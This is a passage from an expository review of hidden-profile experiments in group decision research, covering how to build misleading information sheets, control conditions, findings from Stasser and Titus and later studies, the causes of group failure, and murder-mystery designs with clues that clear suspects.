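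Participants should be able to judge the options without special knowledge, but should not already have opinions about them. Stasser and Titus invented three candidates for student body president. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues invented three cities that might host an international sporting event. If the cities had been real, participants would have already known things about them, and the experimenters would not have known which facts each participant had.

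Next, people who will not take part in the experiment rate a pool of possible facts. Stasser and Titus counted a fact as positive if raters on average found it both desirable and important in a candidate, as negative if they found it important and moderately undesirable, and as neutral if they found it unimportant or neither good nor bad. They left out anything extremely undesirable because it would have made a candidate unrealistic. Such a fact might also have outweighed several positive ones, in which case counting positive and negative facts would not have identified the best candidate.

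Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, were stricter. For a case about hiring an airline pilot, they asked 112 students to rate 100 statements and kept the 40 that were most clearly favourable or unfavourable and most alike in importance. For example, being able to concentrate for long periods counted in a candidate's favour, and having a reputation as a know-it-all counted against them.

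The experimenter can now fix the totals and decide which members receive which facts. Stasser and Titus used 16 facts about each of three candidates, and groups of four. They designed one version of the hidden profile to make all four members prefer candidate B, and another to make two prefer B and two prefer C. The table gives the numbers of positive, neutral and negative facts, in that order.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
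|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set | 8, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Agreement version: every member | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 1, 8, 1 |
| Split version: two members | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Split version: the other two | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 6, 0 |

In both versions, each member received ten facts about each candidate: the eight shared facts and two of the eight unshared ones. All of A's drawbacks were shared and all eight of A's merits were unshared, so each member saw only two of the merits. In the agreement version, B's merits were shared and B's drawbacks were unshared. If each positive fact counts as +1 and each negative fact as −1, A scores 4 on the complete set and the other candidates score 0. On a member's own sheet in the agreement version, A scores −2, B +3 and C 0.

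Participants may weigh the facts differently from these scores, so the experimenter has to check that the sheets really mislead people. Stasser and Titus asked participants for their private preferences before discussion. In the agreement version, 61 per cent preferred B, but 25 per cent preferred A. At that rate, about 68 per cent of random groups of four (1 − 0.75⁴) would include somebody who could speak up for A, the best candidate, from the start.

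Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their sheets on 83 students before the main experiment. The best candidate had seven merits and three drawbacks, and the other three had four merits and six drawbacks each. But each sheet listed only three of the best candidate's merits and all three drawbacks, while it listed all four merits and only two drawbacks for each of the others. Only 9 of the 83 students (11 per cent) chose the best candidate, and the rest split fairly evenly among the other three. At that rate, about 71 per cent of randomly formed groups of three would start with nobody in favour of the best candidate.

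The check has to cover every version of the sheet. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), which compares groups of AI systems with groups of people, describes the requirement in words as no member being able to find the right option alone. But its formal definition requires only that at least one member starts out wrong, so a group could meet it even if three members already knew the answer.

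It also helps to build a second version in which a different option is best, in case people favour a particular name or position on the page. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did this and found no difference between the two versions. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes two parallel sets of problems with the same structure and difficulty, which let the researchers compare a test with AI teammates to one with human teammates.

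### The full-information condition

Suppose that 20 per cent of groups choose A when the facts are distributed as a hidden profile. The other groups may have failed to pool their facts, or they may have pooled them and disagreed with the raters about A. To find out which, the experimenter runs a full-information condition, in which other groups discuss the same options under the same rules but every member receives all the facts. In the 1985 experiment, 83 per cent of the full-information groups chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the groups with distributed facts.

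The full-information result also gives a realistic upper limit for accuracy. Li and colleagues tested 24 groups of four people on three hidden profiles. People who had all the facts chose the right option 60.4 per cent of the time before any discussion, while people with distributed facts chose it 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion. Distributing the facts could therefore explain a shortfall of about 22 percentage points, rather than the more than 60 points between 38.5 per cent and a perfect score.

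Members in the full-information condition have more to read, which complicates the comparison with hidden-profile groups. In the 1985 experiment they had 48 facts to learn instead of 30, and Stasser and Titus suspected that this overloaded them. They also see all the facts at once, whereas members of a hidden-profile group form an impression from misleading facts and hear the others later. The order matters. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals their own facts about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came up. Those who had started with misleading facts still hardly ever found the best candidate. An experimenter who wants to blame poor sharing for a group's failure should therefore add a condition in which people work alone and receive the missing facts after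 the misleading ones.

### Design choices that change the difficulty

The groups in these studies had three, four or five members. In a larger group, each member holds fewer of the unshared facts. If six people divided the six unshared facts in the example above, each would see two facts for A and four for B, so the sheets would be more misleading. More people would also have to speak before the group heard the whole case for A. Larger groups also mean fewer groups for the same number of participants, since 300 people make 100 groups of three but only 60 groups of five.

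The margin between the options determines how many unshared facts the group has to uncover. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compare their pilot case with one of their earlier cases, in which the best option had six merits and three drawbacks and each of the others had three merits and three drawbacks. They argue that because the margin was narrower in the earlier case, groups had to bring out a larger share of the facts before the best option stood out.

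With only two options, anybody who disagrees with a mistaken majority must be right. An experimenter then cannot tell whether a group did well because its members disagreed or because one of them already had the answer. A third option allows two members to disagree while both are wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wanted groups of three in which everyone disagreed and nobody was right, so they needed four options. They also had participants state their preferences before assigning them to groups. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement through the information sheets alone, and a later reanalysis found that at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences.

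Letting members keep their sheets during discussion can make a hidden profile much easier to solve. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes ran a version of the 1985 task with 24 students, who met in new groups of four each round. Groups chose the best candidate 12 times out of 12 when they kept their sheets, but 2 times out of 18 when they had to hand them in. The rounds with sheets always came last, so practice may have helped, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

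Members who had handed in their sheets remembered only a third of the facts. Lightle and colleagues calculated what this would do to a group whose members told each other everything they remembered. Let *p* be the probability that a member remembers any given fact. An unshared fact reaches the group with probability *p*, because only one person can supply it. A shared fact reaches a group of four with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, because any of the four can supply it. When *p* is one third, *q* is about 80 per cent. A positive fact was worth $1 in this experiment and a negative one cost 50 cents, so in the agreement version A looks better than B on average only if

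8*p* − 2*q* > 4*q* − 2*p*

The left side is the value of A's eight unshared merits minus the penalty for its four shared drawbacks. The right side is the value of B's four shared merits minus the penalty for its four unshared drawbacks. The inequality holds only when *p* is above 0.58, so these groups would usually have chosen wrongly even after a completely open discussion.

Lightle and colleagues then cut the task to seven facts per candidate and gave each member four of the seven. Members now remembered 85 per cent of what they had read, though the task remained hard. An experimenter who is not studying memory should use a short list or let people keep their sheets. Letting them keep the sheets is also more realistic in a study of reviewers, who normally have the document in front of them.

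Experimenters also differ in what they tell participants. Stasser and Titus told everyone, including those with complete sheets, that members' information might not be entirely identical. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told participants that each member had some unique facts, that one candidate was clearly the best, and that the group's task was to find that candidate. Li and colleagues did not tell their AI systems that information might differ. Without that warning, a group may fail because nobody sees a reason to ask what the others know. Telling a group that a best answer exists gives it a hint that most committees lack. Alsobay and colleagues varied the reminder within their experiment, showing it to only some groups.

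Asking members for their preferences before discussion may affect the result by committing them to an early choice. According to *Simple Heuristics and Information Sharing in Groups*, groups can solve hidden profiles if members arrive without a settled opinion and the facts describe every option on the same attributes. To avoid prompting an early choice, an experimenter can test the sheets on separate participants, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did, and ask the groups nothing beforehand.

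### Whether the best option is the correct one

Stasser and Titus called A the "best" candidate because the facts available to the group mostly favoured him. "We do not mean that this alternative is correct," they wrote in a footnote. They treated the choice as a judgemental task and added that further facts might have favoured somebody else. Later researchers have been less cautious. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues speak of the "correct solution" and treat their pilot case as an intellective task, because they think a group that has pooled its facts can prove to itself that one candidate has the strongest record.

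Reimer and Hoffrage (2003), in *Information Aggregation in Groups*, object that this kind of correctness comes from a scoring rule. The experimenter weights all merits and drawbacks equally and counts any choice other than the top-scoring candidate as a mistake, without any outside measure of who would do the job best. Under this rule, a group can never do better by ignoring half the facts.

A computer simulation tested equal weighting on job candidates whose true quality was known. Simulated committees of four chose among three candidates, using 20 yes-or-no facts about each. Some committees added up all the facts, giving each the same weight. Others started with the most reliable fact and used the next only to break a tie. When the reliability of the facts declined evenly from best to worst, adding up did better, scoring 89 per cent against 78 in one setting and 61 against 56 in another.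 When a few facts were much more reliable than the rest, adding up did worse, scoring 55 per cent against 73 and 46 against 61. Real committees seldom know exactly which facts are most reliable, as the simulated ones did, but the candidate with the most merits still may not be the best one.

How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. To show that groups choose differently when their facts are scattered, the experimenter only has to compare them with groups in the full-information condition, and doesn't need to know who would make the best president. To say that a group judged *wrongly*, the experimenter needs a reason for calling the answer correct that participants would also accept. In the 1985 experiment, a third of the individuals who had complete information preferred somebody other than A before discussion, and it is hard to say that they made an error.

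One remedy is to use facts that rule options out. In an evacuation task by Li and colleagues, a group must flee to West City, East Town or North Hill. Everyone knows that the two towns are better supplied, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One member knows that the river is almost as high as the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts close the bridge and the tunnel, so the towns' advantages no longer matter and the group should choose North Hill, which can still be reached by road.

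Other researchers have used the same principle. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) describes a task for AI agents with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each of which logically constrains the answer. The murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) is an older example. The drawback is that members have to draw inferences as well as exchange facts. Across the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to people, four in ten participants who had all the facts still chose the wrong answer.

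The experimenter can also assign a payoff to each fact, as Lightle and colleagues did. Student participants saw only whether a candidate's age, work experience or military service counted as positive, neutral or negative, and they earned the total value of the candidate their group chose. Nobody could reasonably dispute the answer, and before discussion, 43 of 48 individual preferences in the agreement rounds were for the intended wrong candidate. But members can only argue about who remembers the values correctly, so the task tests whether they can pool information and hardly tests their judgement.

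Alsobay and colleagues kept meaningful facts and stated a scoring rule: +1 for a positive fact, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. Their three cities scored 6, 2 and 0, and the city that scored 2 looked best on every member's sheet. Other researchers can use the rule to check the answer key, but participants who don't accept it could still have good reasons to choose another city, for example if they care more about transport than about the weather. Facts that rule options out are better for experiments that need a ground truth in the strict sense, provided that people who receive all the facts can usually work out the answer.

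## How groups perform on hidden profiles, and why they fail

Groups usually choose the wrong option on a hidden profile, even when their members want the right answer and have time to talk. Researchers disagree more about the cause than about the result. Members may never mention the decisive facts, may settle on a favourite before hearing them, or may hear them and give them too little weight. The final choice alone doesn't show which cause was responsible, so researchers have built experiments that isolate each one.

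### The 1985 results in full

Stasser and Titus tested 228 students in 57 groups of four. Eighteen groups received all the facts, 21 had the agreement version of the hidden profile and 18 had the split version. The students read their sheets, privately named a favourite, handed the sheets in and wrote down everything they could remember. After their group had chosen, they again privately named a favourite and wrote down what they remembered.

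| | Members for A before | Groups that chose A | Members for A after | Members for B before | Groups that chose B | Members for B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% | 83% | 85% | 17% | 11% | 11% |
| Agreement version | 25% | 24% | 20% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
| Split version | 21% | 12% | 17% | 46% | 53% | 47% |

If members had pooled their facts, A should have gained support in all three conditions. He gained support only where most members already preferred him, and lost a little in both versions of the hidden profile. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better with the split version, because people who disagree have a reason to explain themselves. Groups did slightly worse with it, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and few groups had the pattern of disagreement that the sheets were meant to produce.

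Members' first preferences predicted their group's choice well. In 47 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, one candidate started with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. The other nine groups started with two members for one candidate and two for another, and all nine chose one of those two. Only one group chose a candidate whom none of its members had preferred at the start.

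Seven of the 38 hidden-profile groups chose A, and each of the seven had at least two members who favoured A from the start. This fits "truth-supported wins". Given how many individuals preferred A before discussion, "truth-supported wins" predicts about 9 correct groups out of 38, whereas "truth wins" predicts about 25. A lone supporter of A had a weak case to put to the others, since their own sheet listed two merits and four drawbacks for A.

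The recall tests suggest what the groups had discussed. Members of hidden-profile groups had the most to learn about the drawbacks of the candidate they chose, because each member had seen only some of them before the meeting. After discussion, they did not recall significantly more of these drawbacks, but they did recall more of the candidate's merits, which most of them had already read. In the full-information groups, members recalled fewer of the chosen candidate's drawbacks after discussion than before. Discussion therefore made people's views of the candidates more one-sided in every condition, but in the full-information groups those views usually favoured the best candidate.

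### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis of 25 years of research by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups are eight times less likely to succeed on a hidden profile than with full information. If the figure is a ratio of odds, as is common in meta-analysis, the gap is smaller than it sounds. For example, if 80 per cent of fully informed groups succeed, their odds of success are four to one. Dividing those odds by eight gives one to two, so a third of hidden-profile groups would succeed. Dividing the percentage by eight would give only 10 per cent.

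The meta-analysis also compared two measures of discussion: information coverage, which is how much of their unshared information members mention, and discussion focus, which is how much of the discussion is about unshared facts. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report that coverage correlated at 0.56 with the quality of the decision, and focus at only 0.25. That makes sense, because a group needs to hear a decisive fact only once, and spending the rest of the meeting on familiar facts does no harm. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony* cites research in which larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts, without necessarily mentioning more unshared facts or making better decisions.

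An earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which Jarrett (2009) summarised for the British Psychological Society, also found that groups spend most of their time discussing what everyone already knows. Groups did better on intellective tasks than when they sought a consensus of opinion.

These correlations do not show that bringing out more facts would improve decisions by a corresponding amount. A group that includes two supporters of the best option will probably hear more facts in favour of that option, and will also be more likely to choose it. To learn what causes the failures, an experimenter has to control who hears which facts, and when.

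### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups could fail even if nobody had any bias at all. Suppose that each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. By the same reasoning as for remembered facts, the chance that the group hears a fact known to *n* members is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member of a group of four independently has a 30 per cent chance (*p* = 0.3) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one.

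In the agreement version of the 1985 task, a group would on average hear 2.4 of A's eight unshared merits and 3 of A's four shared drawbacks. It would hear 3 of B's four shared merits and 1.2 of B's four unshared drawbacks. If each merit counts +1 and each drawback −1, A would score about −0.6 in the discussion and B about +1.8, although A leads by 4 points when all the information is counted.

Adding members widens the gap between shared and unshared facts. In a group of six, a shared fact would come up 88 per cent of the time and an unshared one still only 30 per cent. In a group of four, the gap is widest, at 47 percentage points, when *p* is about 0.37. It almost vanishes when people mention nearly everything they know.

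Stasser and Titus added a second tendency to this model. They argued that facts supporting a member's favourite come to mind more easily, and that people in a debate expect one another to argue for their own side. For both reasons, *p* would be higher for these facts than for facts against the favourite. In a hidden profile, most of the unshared facts go against members' favourites, so both tendencies would make those facts less likely to be mentioned.

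In the experiment by Lightle and colleagues, groups always succeeded with their sheets and nearly always failed without them, which is the clearest evidence that missing facts can cause failure. Every member of a group earned the same amount from the chosen candidate, so nobody had a selfish reason to hide a fact or push for a different choice. The money made first preferences much more uniform than in the 1985 study, but it didn't help groups that had to rely on memory.

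### Facts that members remember wrongly

Memory still limited groups when Lightle and colleagues cut the task to seven facts per candidate. Thirty-two students, regrouped in fours for each of five rounds, made 40 group decisions. If members had shared everything they remembered correctly and made no mistakes, the groups should have found the best candidate 78 per cent of the time. They chose that candidate 14 times, or 35 per cent. This was still a large improvement on the members' first preferences, only 5 per cent of which were for the best candidate.

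Forgetting caused very little of the shortfall. Members left out only 2.4 per cent of the facts on their sheets but got 12.7 per cent wrong, for example by writing "positive" where the sheet had said "negative". Groups corrected 124 of 141 mistakes about shared facts, which the other members had also seen, but nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared fact, because only one member had seen it. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the wrong option, so a group that corrects every mistake it can will fix errors in the case for the wrong option and leave errors in the case for the right one.

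Lightle and colleagues call this the group correction factor. They estimated that if groups had corrected mistakes about unshared facts as often as mistakes about shared ones, the success rate would have risen from 35 to about 67 per cent. Other flaws in members' memories seemed to matter less. Some people remembered far less than others, but allowing for this lowered the predicted success rate only from 78 to 77 per cent. Members were also worse at recalling the drawbacks of their favourite than other facts (76 per cent, against an average of 85 per cent). Removing that bias and the mistakes that went with it would have raised the success rate to 40.5 per cent at most.

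The groups' own notes support this account. Each group had a checklist for recording the candidates' ratings, and 60 per cent of the checklists were completely filled in. In 93 per cent of cases the group chose a candidate with the highest or joint-highest total on its checklist. So these groups exchanged facts and added them up sensibly, but some of the facts were wrong.

This also means that a group may have a good reason to keep returning to shared facts, a habit researchers usually count as a failing. Its members may remember the facts differently and be trying to establish who is right.

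Mistakes of this kind may matter less elsewhere. The students saw only bare ratings, and it is easier to confuse "positive" with "negative" than to forget whether a candidate wants longer visiting hours. Lightle and colleagues reply that people may make even more errors with meaningful facts. They point to the 25 per cent of students in the 1985 agreement version who preferred A although their sheets favoured B. If all of these students had misjudged their facts, the error rate would have been about 30 per cent. Lightle and colleagues admit that this assumption is extreme, and many of those students may have cared more about A's two merits. The 40 decisions also came from only 32 people who met repeatedly, so the estimates are less certain than if they had come from 40 separate groups.

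The payments fixed the value of every rating, so the experiment also cannot show how much people discount facts whose value is debatable.

### Agreement before the facts are out

Groups may also fail because members use the meeting to negotiate between their favourites. Each member says whom they prefer, a majority emerges, and the group then talks mainly about whether the minority can accept the majority's choice. In a hidden profile, hardly anyone prefers the best option at first, so negotiating will almost never lead the group to it.

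The 1985 results fit this account, since the largest faction nearly always won. But they would look much the same if members had talked with open minds and heard mostly facts in favour of B. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to vary what members know about one another's preferences while keeping the facts they are given the same.

*Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura, 2021) describes experiments in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave individuals invented information about the preferences of fictitious group members. Of the people who saw these preferences, 28 per cent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 per cent of those who did not. Seeing the preferences reduced success even when one of them was for the best option. In a further experiment with real groups, 40 per cent of groups found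 the best option when they had to exchange facts about the options before revealing their preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first. The 2021 paper cites similar figures from a 2012 paper by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in which 55 per cent of groups succeeded without an initial exchange of preferences and 22 per cent with one.

The experiment with fictitious colleagues is the more informative of the two, although it involved no real groups. When real groups postpone sharing their preferences, they may also talk for longer or cover the facts in a better order, and either could explain their success. Participants who only read about others' preferences could not negotiate or end a discussion early. So knowing what others think must also affect how people treat the facts, perhaps because a question seems to need less thought when others appear to have settled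 it.

Approval can then keep the discussion on facts that support what people already prefer. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people believed they were exchanging information with a partner, whom the researchers had invented. People rated the partner more highly for mentioning facts that supported their own preference. Those who received positive feedback for mentioning such facts then discussed more of them. Unwelcome facts can therefore drop out of a group's conversation without anyone hiding them.

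### Facts that members hear and discount

A group could avoid all these problems and still fail, because people tend to keep a mistaken first choice even when they have all the facts. Researchers call this the individual preference effect. In a study by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, most participants chose wrongly even after reading a discussion that contained every fact. They also rated each fact for accuracy and importance, and gave higher ratings to facts that supported their first preference. This difference helped to explain why they stuck to that preference.

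People examine a fact more closely when it contradicts what they already believe, because the contradiction suggests that something is wrong, and the harder they look for weaknesses, the more they find. A fact that fits their beliefs seems to need no checking. People can do this without being stubborn or vain. Somebody who reads that their favourite candidate is impatient with students may wonder who complained and how long ago, but is unlikely to ask the same about a compliment.

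Another possible explanation is that people with a misleading set may have trusted the facts supporting their mistaken first choice because others vouched for them. Whenever somebody in the written discussion mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too, and most of these confirmed facts supported that choice. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, using three candidates for a professorship, of whom A was the best. All participants read a discussion in which the confirmed facts favoured B, but each participant's first set of facts favoured either A, B or C.

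| First set of facts favoured | Final choice A | Final choice B | Final choice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| C | 23% | 19% | 58% |

People who started with C were just as likely to stay with their first choice as people who started with B, even though their supposed colleagues had confirmed facts in favour of B. The effect therefore did not require agreement from others. The table covers 75 of the 90 participants. Most of the other 15 had not formed the intended first preference, and including all 90 did not change which differences were statistically significant.

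In their second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the discussion with three plain lists of facts. Each list favoured B, but together they showed that A was the best candidate. Some participants read one list, named a favourite, and then received the other two lists. Only 4 of 16 (25 per cent) finally chose A. Others received the same three lists all at once and chose only once, and 78 per cent of them chose A. When people read all the facts on one list without repetitions, 87 per cent chose A.

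The difference between 25 and 78 per cent is the strongest evidence that a first impression can prevent people from using later facts. It is less clear which part of the procedure caused the difference. The people who did badly had named a favourite, but they had also read one list first, and the researchers had labelled that list "your information" instead of attributing it to a colleague. Other research shows that people value facts more when they regard them as their own. An experiment on reviewers would have to separate these possible causes to show whether reviewers should avoid giving an early verdict or avoid reading one side first.

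The same experiment included real groups of three, each of whose members had read one of the lists. Only 1 of 15 found the best candidate, while all five of the fully informed groups did. Faulmüller and colleagues then asked how groups would have done if every member had heard all the facts and only the individual preference effect had held them back. They took 25 per cent as the chance that such a member would favour A. If groups followed the majority, two or three members would have to be right:

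3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.16

If one correct member could always persuade the others, the figure would be

1 − 0.75³ = 0.58

The 16 per cent success rate predicted under majority rule is not significantly different from the observed 7 per cent, so the individual effect alone could account for nearly all the failures. Even under "truth wins", 42 per cent of groups would fail. But these predictions are based on only 4 of 16 individuals solving the task. The true individual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 52 per cent, which would put the predicted group success rate under "truth wins" between 20 and 89 per cent. The often-repeated claim that this effect alone would defeat almost half of all groups is therefore a rough estimate from a small sample.

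The explanations also overlap. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003) found that people preferred to discuss and ask for facts that supported their own choice (*Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*), so a bias in individual judgement can become a bias in what the group hears. Group opinion can also affect individual judgement. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that being in the majority strengthened people's bias towards facts that fitted their preference, at least when the facts were unshared (*Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*).

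Some people seem better than others at revising a first choice. When Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura combined nine studies of individuals, women improved more than men after receiving the full facts. Men and women did equally well when they had all the facts on one page from the start. All nine studies came from the same research group, and earlier work on reasoning gave grounds for predicting a difference in either direction, so the finding needs testing by other researchers.

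*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers a rival explanation at the individual level: people fail to allow for repetition. Somebody who hears three colleagues mention the same merit may treat it as three merits. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody repeated the shared facts. But the people who received all three of Faulmüller's lists at once saw every shared fact three times and did nearly as well (78 per cent) as those who saw each fact once (87 per cent). These conditions had only 18 and 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of repetition.

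### Measurements that separate the causes

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, distinguish the discussion of facts from the processing of facts, and ask how intensive and how biased each is. This distinction helps with measurement because a transcript shows a good deal about the discussion but little about the processing. To measure processing, an experimenter also needs members' private answers.

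The basic record lists every mention of every fact, with the time and the speaker. The experimenter can use it to calculate coverage, focus and the number of repetitions. *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality*, for example, measured unshared facts as a proportion of all the facts exchanged, and found that groups with a higher proportion made better decisions. The experimenter also needs members' private preferences before, during and after the discussion, and a test of what they remember. Ratings of each fact's importance can show whether members remember an unwelcome fact but dismiss it.

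| Measurement | If facts go unmentioned | If members agree too early | If members discount facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Few unshared facts come up at any stage | Unshared facts stop coming up once a favourite emerges | Enough unshared facts may come up to reveal the best option |
| Repetitions | Shared facts recur because more people can raise them | Facts for the favourite recur after it has emerged | Members mention unwelcome facts once and then drop them |
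| Preferences over time | Private preferences follow the balance of the facts mentioned | The group agrees publicly while some members still have private doubts | Private preferences stay the same after the decisive facts come out |
| Recall and ratings | Members don't know the other members' unshared facts | Members know little that came up after the favourite emerged, if anything did | Members can recall the unwelcome facts but rate them as weak |

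With these records, an experimenter can examine each failed group, first applying the scoring rule to the facts the group mentioned. If those facts favour the wrong option, the group decided sensibly on what it heard, and the problem was what members told each other. Comparing the mentions with the original sheets then shows whether members left facts out or got them wrong. A count of mentions alone would miss errors like those Lightle and colleagues found.

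If the facts mentioned in the discussion favour the best option and the group still rejected it, the members' private preferences can help explain why. A member who privately preferred the best option after the discussion but voted with the others gave way to the majority. If all the members still preferred the wrong option, they probably discounted what they had heard, and their ratings of the facts should confirm this. It also helps to know when the group first agreed, because a group that settled after two minutes and mentioned the decisive facts in the tenth may have heard them only as objections to a decision it had already made.

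Repetitions are the hardest of these measurements to interpret. A member may repeat a shared fact to support the option they prefer, to check that they remember it correctly, or because nobody has anything new to add, so the experimenter needs to record why each repetition was made. A repetition that follows a disagreement about the fact is probably an attempt to correct a mistake.

These records cannot show what would have happened under other conditions, so testing each suspected cause also requires a comparison condition without it. Letting groups keep their sheets removes most failures of memory, and making them share facts before stating preferences delays early agreement. To measure discounting, the experimenter can compare individuals who receive the misleading facts first with others who receive everything at once. An experimenter who can afford only one extra condition should probably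 choose the one in which individuals start with the misleading facts, because it shows how many people would still be wrong after a perfect exchange of information.

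## Murder mysteries and other cases built from clues

In a mystery, one good alibi can outweigh any number of suspicious facts. The group can ask whether each suspect had the motive, means and opportunity to commit the crime, and find the culprit by clearing everyone who lacked one of these. By contrast, people choosing among job candidates have to weigh merits against drawbacks, and they may reasonably disagree about how much each one matters.

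TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, wrote a mystery of this type in which two players investigate a murder at an inn. The players are told that only one suspect had a motive, access to the weapon and the opportunity to kill, and that nobody had an accomplice. Without the rule about accomplices, an alibi would not clear a suspect, who might have sent somebody else.

A murder mystery without clues that clear suspects becomes a matter of judgement. In *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration*, Loyd, Wang and colleagues (2013) used two versions of one murder case. In the first, no testimony cleared any of the three main suspects, so the case had no correct answer, and readers in a pilot test chose each suspect equally often. The second had four suspects, and readers could deduce which one was guilty. Participants might notice little difference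 between the versions, but only the second lets researchers check whether a group judged well.

### A case with three suspects and three detectives

Suppose somebody shot an antiques dealer in his shop between 8 and 9 on a Monday evening. The three group members know that the killer was the dealer's business partner Hart, his nephew Lowe or his assistant Reed. They also know that the killer acted alone and used a pistol from a locked cabinet. Each suspect had been given one of the cabinet's three spare keys, and the killer opened it with one of these.

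| Clue | Who has it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer was about to report Hart to the police for stealing £60,000 | Everyone | Gives Hart a strong motive |
| Lowe owed the dealer £5,000 and had argued with him that afternoon | Everyone | Gives Lowe a motive |
| The dealer was about to dismiss Reed | Everyone | Gives Reed a motive |
| Reed had a ticket for the 7.40 train home, a two-hour journey | Everyone | Seems to clear Reed |
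| Hart was in hospital from 7.30 until 10 | Member 1 | Clears Hart (no opportunity) |
| Lowe's spare key had been in a lawyer's safe since Friday | Member 2 | Clears Lowe (no means) |
| The railway cancelled the 7.40, and the next train left at 9.15 | Member 3 | Removes Reed's apparent alibi |

Member 1 knows that Hart is innocent and thinks Reed was on a train, and so suspects Lowe. Member 2 can rule out Lowe, and so suspects Hart. Member 3 cannot rule out anybody, but will probably choose Hart, who had the strongest motive. A vote would convict Hart by two to one, although Member 1 could prove that Hart was in hospital. When the members pool their clues, only Reed remains a suspect. Nobody has to decide how much a motive counts against an alibi, and further evidence of Hart's dishonesty would not change the answer.

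Li and colleagues recommend a similar table in their instructions to an AI model that writes hidden profiles. It has a row for each fact and a column for each option, and the writer marks which options remain possible given each fact. The dealer's case also meets their requirement that no member can find the answer alone, since each unshared clue by itself leaves at least two suspects.

But the table also shows that the group could manage without Member 3. The first two unshared clues rule out everyone but Reed, and a ticket does not prove that Reed travelled, so Member 3's clue only removes a reason for doubt. To make every member necessary, an experimenter could add a fourth suspect whom only Member 3 can clear.

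Stefanczyk, Rokosz and Białek (2022), in *Mere Ownership Effect Is Equally Pronounced in Material and Immaterial Objects*, used a more intricate case, in which somebody has murdered a professor at a guesthouse. Everyone reads about the owner, the professor's wife and a colleague, while the owner's student daughter appears only in passing. Each of three players then receives three more clues, which together suggest a wrong suspect but include one that clears somebody else's suspect:

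- Player 1's clues suggest the owner. But Player 2 knows that the killer's shoes were of a regular size, and the owner's nickname is Bigfoot.
- Player 2's clues suggest the wife. But Player 3 knows that the dying man wrote "Mc" in blood, which fits neither her married name nor her maiden name.
- Player 3's clues suggest the colleague, who was staying on the third floor. But Player 1 knows that the killer's bloody clothes were in a room on the second.

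Only the daughter fits all nine clues. According to the study's *Electronic Supplementary Material 1*, 14 per cent of players suspected someone other than the three decoys before discussion, and 73 per cent did afterwards. The figures before discussion were 19, 12 and 11 per cent for the three sets of clues. Even if all those players suspected the daughter, only about 37 per cent of groups (1 − 0.81 × 0.88 × 0.89) would have included anyone who suspected her at the start. So about half of the successful groups must have found the culprit together after every member had started with the wrong suspect.

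In the 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, by contrast, only one group chose a candidate whom none of its members had preferred. Clues that clear suspects probably explain part of the difference, because each one gives the group a reason to drop a favourite. But the detectives also had easier conditions, since they could look back at their clues during the discussion and earned a bonus if their group named the murderer.

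### Telling a group that the case can be solved

In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart tested whether groups handle the same clues differently when they believe the case has a solution. University students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. The researchers led some groups to believe that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that it was not. When the critical clues were unshared, 67 per cent of the groups that expected a solution found the culprit, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

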